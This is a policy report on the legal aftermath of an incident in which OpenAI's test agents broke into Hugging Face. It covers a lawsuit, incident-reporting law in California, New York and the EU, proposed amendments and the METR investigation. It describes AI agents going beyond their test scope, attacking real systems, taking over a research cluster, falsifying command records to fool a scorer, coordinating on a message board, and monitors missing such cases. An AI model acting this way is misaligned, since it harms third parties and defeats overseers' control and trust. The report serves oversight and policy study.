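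Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed a private lawsuit against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by knowingly causing access to Hugging Face's systems and by introducing a "computer contaminant", and it cites AB 316 in case OpenAI blames the agents. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's claim that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok.

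LASST isn't asking for damages. It doesn't own any of the computers the agents entered, so it can't sue directly under section 502. Its claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices but offers them only injunctions and the return of money or property. To use that law, a plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. That argument has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a threat to its mission. Money it spends on the lawsuit itself does not count.

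Even a complete victory for LASST would pay nothing to Hugging Face, its users or the two account holders. Part of the injunction it wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without permission. OpenAI says it didn't know, so that part might not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. LASST also asks the court to forbid unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which could cover careless testing. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

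## Was OpenAI legally bound to report the incident?

In the episode by Frazier and colleagues, Salib said that AI companies have no duty to disclose incidents like this one. He added that there could be much worse ones and "nobody has to tell us". Without disclosure, a victim can't sue if it doesn't know who attacked it. Hugging Face found out whose agents had attacked it nine days after they broke in, but Services Australia heard nothing from OpenAI for almost three months.

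He was roughly right about the United States. California has a reporting law, but it probably does not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and New York's law is not yet in force. He did not mention the European Union, where OpenAI notified the regulator, though it is unclear whether the law required it to.

Older data breach laws probably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident either. Every US state requires companies to tell people when an intruder obtains certain personal information about them, but that duty falls mainly on whoever holds the data, which here was Hugging Face. There is also little sign that the agents took personal information.

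### California's four triggers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to Mayer Brown (2025), a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

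In a committee analysis of the bill, California State Assembly staff expected this mechanism to help the state track the most dangerous events and respond promptly. That supports Frazier's remark on the podcast, which he credited to Mackenzie Arnold, that the legislators who passed such laws probably thought they had covered incidents like this one. But the definition they wrote is much narrower. The Institute for Law & AI, where Arnold works, divides it into four categories, three of which require serious harm to have already happened.

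| Trigger | What must happen | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them without authorisation, causing death or bodily injury | No known theft of weights and no injuries |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injuries |
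| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No injuries, and known losses far below $1 billion |
| Deception of the developer | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some falsified records, but the increase in risk is debatable |

(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.)

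Loss of control best describes what happened, but an incident counts under that category only if someone is injured. The 700 agents attacked a company that stores software, and nobody was injured, so OpenAI did not have to report the attack. It would have had to report a single agent crashing a clinic's server if a patient had been harmed as a result.

The deception trigger comes closest to applying, since it requires no injury or damage. Some agents did falsify the record of their commands. It is less clear that they were deceiving OpenAI to subvert its "controls or monitoring", because their target was an automated scorer and OpenAI says it saw no effect on the logs it relies on. The Attorney General could reply that the statute covers the use of deceptive techniques, whether or not they work.

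The hardest element is the material increase in catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that risk to include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that could cause a billion dollars of damage. Agents that can break into a well-known technology company, and will falsify their own records, arguably make such an attack more likely. But the falsifications were small and obvious trials, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided that they did not show a material increase. The Institute for Law & AI objects to this test because a developer can't apply it with any confidence.

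SB 53's exemption for evaluations applies only to the deception trigger, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym measures hacking, so OpenAI couldn't easily rely on the exemption. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the law more narrowly, as covering only incidents that happen outside an evaluation, which would exclude the Hugging Face incident.

The state has sided with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the postmortems described the falsified transcripts, so his answer carries more weight on the three reporting triggers that require harm than on deception. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.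 That is a fair account of the law, but it doesn't explain why this incident should be exempt.

Even if the deception trigger applied, the deadline would have been lenient. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to file a report, two weeks after it told the public. If "discovering" the incident means discovering the falsified records, the deadline could have been even later.

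State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report certain events within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. These included failures of technical controls and autonomous behaviour that no user had asked for. Wiener is probably right, but the bill covered only events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that this one did.

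### Which models count, and what a report contains

SB 53 applies only to incidents involving a "frontier model", which it defines as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of training data. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

Public data doesn't settle whether the internal research model exceeded that threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The statute counts later training as well as the original run, so a model that OpenAI built on a larger one could qualify even if the persistence training took little compute. Still, it's odd for the duty to depend on training compute. The same intrusion by a model trained with half as many operations would have harmed Hugging Face just as much, and developers keep finding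 ways to get the same ability from less compute.

Some dangerous agents don't come from frontier developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) identifies the summer's most worrying event as a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, not the Hugging Face intrusion. The researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Under a law that obliges only large developers to report, the person who launched such an attack would probably never report it.

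A report on a qualifying incident can be very short. The developer must state the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and include a "short and plain" description. OpenAI could apparently have complied by giving the dates, citing the deception trigger, ticking a box for internal use and writing two sentences about agents entering another company's servers. A developer may amend its report when it learns more but doesn't have to, and Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to demand a follow-up.

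SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's copy of the bill. The public gets only an annual summary of aggregated data. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they can't share them with other developers whose models might fail in the same way.

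Large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summaries might have mentioned persistent agents in hacking tests, but each developer decides what to assess, so one that assesses less thoroughly has less to disclose.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California passed SB 53 largely to produce evidence for later policy. Under this "trust but verify" approach, developers design their own precautions and the state checks their claims. In this case, the state had nothing to check because of the definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

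### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposed no duty on OpenAI in July because it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Its reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which compares the two bills as they stood in 2025, lists 72 hours for New York and 15 days for California.

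The original New York bill would have suited this incident better than the final law does. An event was reportable under the bill if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been injured, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told the same outlet that the theft of model weights should by itself be a huge red flag for the authorities, and that California's bill had left that gap open. But when New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she had agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version largely uses California's definition. From January, New York will receive reports sooner, but on much the same narrow set of events.

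Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Singer and colleagues trace the New York and Illinois frameworks to SB 53, so a weakness in California's definition can easily spread to other states' laws.

The federal government has started asking for reports without a statute that requires them. In October, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this. The next day, three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for incidents, but the practices are voluntary. According to *AI Goes Off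 Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies still decided how, when and what to report at the end of November. The task force's demand carries political weight, particularly with companies that want government contracts, but a company that ignored it would not obviously be breaking any law.

### The European duty

The EU AI Act contains the only AI reporting duty that plausibly applied to OpenAI in July. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty has existed since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching it until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the intrusion.

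As in California, almost everything depends on a definition. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- somebody's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to property is the only kind of harm that could plausibly cover what happened to Hugging Face, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, "property" here appears to mean physical objects. Hugging Face would have a similar problem if it sued for negligence, because the agents didn't break any machines.

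The definition of a serious incident fits badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems. The Act distinguishes an AI system, a particular setup that people can use for some purpose, from the model inside it. The original proposal dealt with systems. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators added rules for models but reused the definition without adapting it.

The Commission has tried to fix this by issuing guidelines, in which it interprets "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Its examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, in which someone, or the model itself, copies the model out of a secure environment. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, uses similar language. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules,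 and it says it will follow its guidelines.

It's still debatable whether a breach "related to the model" includes an attack *by* the model. The Institute for Law & AI argues that it does, because the word "self" shows that the Commission saw models as possible attackers, and because the Code asks signatories to report when their model's involvement led to a serious breach. The institute also argues that EU courts read a provision in light of its purpose, which here is to tell the regulator about dangers it couldn't otherwise see. This reading is persuasive, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could answer that Hugging Face's servers were neither OpenAI's model nor its infrastructure. That answer would not work for the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July, which fits even the narrow reading.

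The Code is also much more demanding than SB 53. Signatories have five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI's deadline would have been about 25 July. Later reports should cover the chain of events, the company's response and the root cause. With that information, California would have something close to a postmortem.

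### Why GPT-5.6 Sol matters

The other difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. It generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. OpenAI never meant to release the internal research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents, so that model alone might not have triggered the duty to report.

GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's own systems. The definition of a serious incident covers indirect causes, so Sol did not have to lead the attack for the incident to count. The Institute for Law & AI argues that once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI also had to report what the internal model did, because a report that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information".

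The argument depends on how much Sol contributed. If the same 5 per cent share held among the 700 attackers, about 35 were running on Sol. If those agents supplied a useful exploit or credential, it's fair to say the model indirectly led to the breach. If they mostly repeated what other agents had done, OpenAI could argue the breach would have happened anyway. There is also a technical dispute over timing, because Sol came out while the agents were already attacking outside systems. Some legal scholars think this matters little, because a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development.

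A reporting duty that depends on whether a model is purely internal would be hard to defend. If OpenAI had run every agent on the internal model, Hugging Face would have suffered at least as much, but EU regulators would arguably have had no right to know. The Institute for Law & AI suggests extending the duty to purely internal models when they have a substantial effect within the EU, but isn't sure the Act supports that reading. Legislators may have to amend the Act.

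OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out that this was more than California required. But the notification doesn't prove that OpenAI thought it was legally bound to report, because by late July the incident was public, the company had signed the Code, and saying nothing to the regulator would have looked bad.

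The RubyGems attack is a better test of the duty to report, because OpenAI had not publicly connected itself to it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report that attack to the AI Office and hasn't said whether it reported the breach of the Australian health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. Alternatively, at least for RubyGems, OpenAI may not have found the incident in its own records, in which case a clearer definition would not have helped.

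Article 78(5) of the Act lets EU regulators share confidential information with their counterparts elsewhere. US federal or California officials could eventually learn about an incident at a Californian company through reports made to the EU.

### How California might repair its law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) on 18 September, giving the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to AI safety law. Under item 3(d), the agency is to consider adding various kinds of loss of control to the definition of a critical safety incident, so that the definition would cover the cases large developers had recently disclosed.

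The state published the results on 18 November. They propose expanding incident reporting and making much larger changes to testing and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). None of this has changed what a developer must report, because a governor can't amend a statute by order. Newsom, who leaves office in January, was planning another order in early December to help agencies prepare for new AI rules before the legislature passes them (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

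The Institute for Law & AI has published more specific amendments. Its first priority is a list of events that a developer must report whether or not they cause harm:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or copying of unreleased model weights
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure

All of these are observable, so a developer wouldn't have to judge whether the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. The second item would also have applied to OpenAI well before the intrusion. The table shows when a report would have been due after each discovery, first under New York's deadline and then under California's.

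| Discovery at OpenAI | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees the message board and agents on the internet | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: responders trace the board and the agents' route through the network | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

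The report on the June discovery would have been due the day after the agents broke into Hugging Face if the deadline were 15 days, whereas a 72-hour deadline would have got it to Cal OES a week before OpenAI restarted the tests. With a wider definition but no shorter deadline, Cal OES therefore might not have received a report before the break-in, unless OpenAI had also reported what the team saw in May.

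State officials probably would not have understood such a report and acted on it within a week, and they have few powers designed for this kind of investigation. The report might have been more useful inside OpenAI, where the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the board meant. Lawyers and managers normally have to approve a statutory report, so they would have had to ask what the board was and why nobody was stopping the run.

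Other amendments would keep the law current. Cal OES could add new kinds of reportable events by regulation. Frontier developers would have to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including internal models and those still in training, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. The institute also wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a company could otherwise avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

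### Near misses

Both the Institute for Law & AI and GovAI want developers to report near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines these as events that could have caused harm but did not. Such reports can reveal new dangers, show whether a safeguard works and help insurers estimate risk. The failed attack on Artifactory on 8 May is a good example, since it showed what the agent would do when it couldn't finish a task.

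The definition is so broad that it could cover almost anything. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Hoefer explains that the model should have filled in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one on a government website. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. This was another case of an agent going outside a test to finish a task, and although it may seem trivial, the next form an agent submits might authorise a payment.

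For the EU, the Institute for Law & AI would include only near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. For California, it proposes a catch-all for events the developer believes are important to public safety, public health or national security. It says this subjective standard creates no legal uncertainty, because the developer only has to report what it already thinks is serious.

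That is true, but it makes the catch-all a weak safeguard against the mistakes OpenAI made. On 27 June its on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, so they would have been very unlikely to tell the state that it threatened public safety. The list of observable events would have covered the incident despite their misjudgement. GovAI's proposal to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use would also help, because it doesn't depend on how worried the people running a test are.

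### Protection for those who report

A developer that reports an incident gives the state evidence against itself. SB 53 keeps the report from the public but not from the Attorney General, and California has since sued OpenAI. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to put as little in the report as the law allows.

Supporters of a safe harbour want to remove that incentive by promising companies some legal protection if they report promptly and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends pilot schemes. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this gives companies much less protection than immunity would. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the AI Office could go further by not sanctioning companies that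 report, or at least by treating those that report everything as acting in good faith.

Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

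NASA's anonymous reporting system for pilots would be harder to copy for AI because there are few large developers. One pilot among hundreds of thousands is hard to identify, but an anonymous report about agents that attacked a company hosting AI models would identify OpenAI to anyone who reads the news. An AI developer might also treat immunity as permission to run riskier tests, whereas a pilot's employer has little reason to trade safety for a commercial lead over its rivals.

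A sensible safe harbour would be fairly narrow. The state could agree not to use a timely report as evidence against the company and to reduce penalties for honest mistakes, while leaving victims free to prove their losses by other means. The safe harbour should not cover a company that reports the same failure repeatedly without fixing it. Even this narrow version would disadvantage victims, who often need the developer's own account to prove their case.

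SB 53 protects employees who report certain serious risks or violations, and members of the public can also submit incidents to Cal OES. Someone on the team that saw the message board in May could have used one of these routes, but would first have had to recognise what they were seeing as a catastrophic risk.

### The case against a wide duty

The practical objection to a duty to report every circumvention of controls is that the reports could overwhelm Cal OES if Salib is right that agents get out of bounds all the time, which he inferred from the relaxed reaction in May. Anthropic's first search found that roughly one run in 23,500 had reached somebody else's real systems. At that rate, a million similar tests would produce about 43 such runs, and lesser violations are presumably far more common. An agency with a few specialists might miss the important report among hundreds of harmless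 ones. Singer and colleagues count the triage of incident reports among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk.

Better drafting could solve part of this problem. Anthropic's six runs made up three incidents, and the law could require one report per incident and a quarterly list of minor violations. But the agency would still need people who can tell which sandbox escapes matter, and Salib himself thinks there are far too few of them.

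A wide duty could also make companies less candid. OpenAI told the public much more in its voluntary postmortem than SB 53 would have required. If a form with four short entries becomes the legal standard, a company may file the form and disclose nothing more, especially when anything extra could end up in a lawsuit. Engineers may also write less down if each internal warning could trigger a 15-day reporting deadline. And a published report about an unpatched flaw, like the one in the Australian health portal, could help attackers.

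These are good reasons to keep early reports confidential and to protect honest ones, but weaker reasons to have no duty to report. OpenAI was open about the Hugging Face incident after Hugging Face had already gone public and called in the police. It waited four weeks to tell Services Australia about a breach that nobody else had noticed, and it apparently never contacted RubyGems. Voluntary disclosure seems to work worst for incidents that only the developer knows about, which are the ones a reporting law is meant to bring to light.

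The objection about duplication is easier to answer. During a single emergency, a developer could soon face separate forms and deadlines from California, New York, Illinois, the federal government and the EU. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting Cal OES designate an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule that companies can follow instead, but Congress hasn't yet passed one. OpenAI has called for common global standards on incident reporting. These would greatly reduce its paperwork and could also help regulators, as long as they don't use California's current definition.

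## Who investigates when a developer's own agents cause harm?

After the authorities receive a report of an incident, somebody still has to find out why it happened. No US agency had that job for AI in July 2026, so OpenAI picked its own outside investigators. The public would know much less without their work, but under their terms they could not examine the decisions that matter most in judging whether OpenAI was careless.

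### What OpenAI agreed to

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. The agreement, as Wijk and colleagues describe it, limited them to seven questions:

- which models took part, and what OpenAI was using them for
- what instructions the agents had
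- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
- whether they tried to conceal what they were doing
- whether they worked together, and how
- whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. The other questions closely follow a list METR had published shortly before. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from 7 July or later.

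The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. They did not ask how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July fell outside the period they examined. Frazier added on the podcast that the inquiry left out the culture and personnel decisions that had allowed testing to continue after May.

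The alert of 27 June fell within the dates, but OpenAI's response to it was not one of the seven questions. So no outsider has publicly examined why staff let the test continue, or who decided to restart it on 7 July and what they knew. A negligence claim would depend heavily on both.

METR does not charge companies for these assessments, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, while METR could describe the terms and say whether the deletions mattered. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the deletions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked deletion covers how OpenAI trained and used the internal research model. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed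 only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

### Why two days were not enough

During the investigators' first visit, which ended on 31 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, and then about 200 more. The full record of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they asked for much broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted, because assembling the data would have taken much more time, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

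On that second visit, the investigators picked random messages from the board and found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the investigators' transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the main board, which produced almost 1,200 transcripts. The investigators returned on 15 and 16 August and traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and probably identified the agent behind another six. They estimate that their final set of about 1,300 transcripts captures a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July.

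The investigators discovered the falsified records, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, only on their last visit. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their search missed cases they already knew about, and they cannot rule out better-hidden ones. If OpenAI had limited them to two days, they would probably have treated the transcripts as a reliable record.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back and for giving them more data than it had to. But it could have stopped after the first visit, and the published report would have been based on transcripts the company had chosen.

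### An investigation by the suspect's twin

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would total 2.6 billion tokens, and one person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators ran twelve searches across the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, but did not have time to read much of what three of the searches returned.

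The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

A less obvious problem was that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

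Copies of Sol had also taken part in the attack. In the episode by Frazier and colleagues, Salib found it slightly weird to use GPT models to investigate other GPT models, and would have preferred Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying to them, but they are not confident they would have caught it.

Salib's suggestion would require OpenAI to send a rival billions of tokens of its unreleased model's reasoning, which it is unlikely to want to do. OpenAI could avoid this by running an openly available model on its own machines, though that model would probably be a worse investigator. Anthropic has a similar problem. When it tested new monitoring software on its own three main incidents, it found that the monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and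 the monitor treated this as true.

The investigators could not run the internal research model at all, which was a bigger gap. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was sensible for a model that had just broken into two companies, but it ruled out the best way to test an explanation.

Anthropic's incidents show what investigators can learn by rerunning a model with altered evidence. In July the company said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the targets were real barely changed the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims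 about the model's beliefs based solely on what the model wrote. Wijk and colleagues had to rely largely on written reasoning to infer what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve, and they could not run the same experiment on the model that did most of the damage.

### What METR had asked for

Before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, METR had set out what a proper investigation would require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. In May, METR had already published 44 cases in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

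An investigation of this kind would first establish what the agents did, and then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour. It would also assess whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the behaviour. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry was of the narrower kind.

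| METR's July proposal | The OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the training data, for the most thorough inquiries | Out of scope |
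| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site |

The training data is probably the most serious omission for anyone who wants to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's review found tasks that had rewarded models for going out of bounds. An investigator could remove those tasks, retrain the model and see whether it still tried to escape. If it did, OpenAI would be fixing the wrong thing. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so an investigator might have to start with a small one and hope the result carried over.

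### How independent was it?

Critics object to calling the inquiry independent. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and computing power, and could delete text before publication. It can also decline to invite METR next time.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. They add that OpenAI was very forthcoming and that bringing in outsiders so early sets a strong precedent.

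The admission is to their credit, but readers can't tell from it what a blunter report would have included. A judgment call could be as minor as choosing a polite adjective or as serious as moving a damaging fact into an appendix.

The report doesn't read like a whitewash, though. It records that agents knew the attack was out of scope, that ethical doubts very rarely stopped them, and that none tried to alert a human. Its account of the altered transcripts is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, which would be surprising if the company had controlled the conclusions. The more serious complaint is that the investigators addressed a narrow set of questions. A company can get credit for an outside review that way, even if honest investigators never examine the events that reflect worst on it.

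### What an air accident inquiry would have changed

Salib compared the oversight he wants to the large investigation that follows an air crash, in which investigators get a lot of access. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. It determines the probable cause and recommends how to prevent another accident, but it can't write rules or impose fines. Other agencies decide how to respond.

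Independence would have made the biggest difference. In 1974 Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation so that it could criticise the department's own aviation regulator. The board decides what to examine. Airlines and manufacturers supply engineers and information because they know their machines best, but the board writes the findings. This arrangement would suit AI rather well, since only OpenAI understood its own systems in July. An investigator free to decide what to examine would almost certainly have asked about the restart on 7 July, and would have followed the agents into OpenAI's research cluster instead of stopping at 13 July.

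The board can also issue subpoenas and inspect records, whereas METR had to ask. METR requested broader data on 3 August and received something close to it on 15 August. Legal powers would not necessarily have made OpenAI's engineers faster, but they would have removed the option of proceeding without the data. They might also have helped establish what stopped so many of the agents at once on 12 July, which nobody knew and Frazier rightly found troubling. An investigator could have demanded the records of whatever system shut the agents down, if such records exist.

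After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and related documents until the investigating board releases them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had held administrator rights over the machines that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially changed the messages, but they can't rule it out. Technical resets had also wiped parts of many transcripts. A preservation rule would not have prevented either problem, because no one at OpenAI knew before 19 July that there was anything to preserve. It could have helped with the internal research model if it had required OpenAI to keep a working copy on isolated machines for investigators.

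The National Transportation Safety Board normally publishes its factual evidence along with its conclusions. An airline can comment on the facts but can't remove any. The law still limits what the board can release. For example, it can publish relevant parts of a cockpit recording only as a transcript, and it can disclose trade secrets only when safety requires it. Under similar rules, OpenAI could still have kept its training methods from competitors, but someone else would have decided whether the public needed to know how it had made the model so persistent. Some details should stay secret in any case, because a full account of the agents' techniques would help criminals.

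Congress funds the board at roughly $140 million a year. The METR inquiry was very cheap by comparison. Ten like it would need about $4 million of computing at OpenAI's list prices, plus salaries. Public funding would also let investigators buy computing from a company other than the one they are investigating.

Even with money and legal powers, investigators would still lack a method. Air accident investigators, by contrast, have decades of experience with metal fatigue and pilot error. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the inquiry, worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could check. She proposes publishing the evidence, because nobody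 can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgments.

### Government or private investigators?

Salib left open whether investigators should work for the government or for competing private bodies. Private bodies have the people. Such investigators are scarce, and AI companies can pay them much more than a government agency can. METR also started work on the day it reached agreement with OpenAI, which few agencies could match. Competition is a weaker argument. If developers choose among rival investigators, they have a reason to pick the gentlest, and an investigator that wants repeat business has a reason to be gentle. The California Legislature has nevertheless shown interest in private oversight. Around the end of August it passed SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature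 Advances IVO Framework*. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

A government investigator can compel evidence and doesn't need an invitation, but it isn't necessarily independent, so an AI investigator would need to be created by statute. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order to study major cyberattacks, published a scathing report on Microsoft in 2024 without subpoena power. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were examining a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies.

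The investigator should probably also be separate from any agency that tests models. Britain's AI Security Institute has plenty of expertise, but one of the summer's incidents happened during its testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the test deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The institute published a candid account, but an agency in that position shouldn't be the only body to judge what went wrong.

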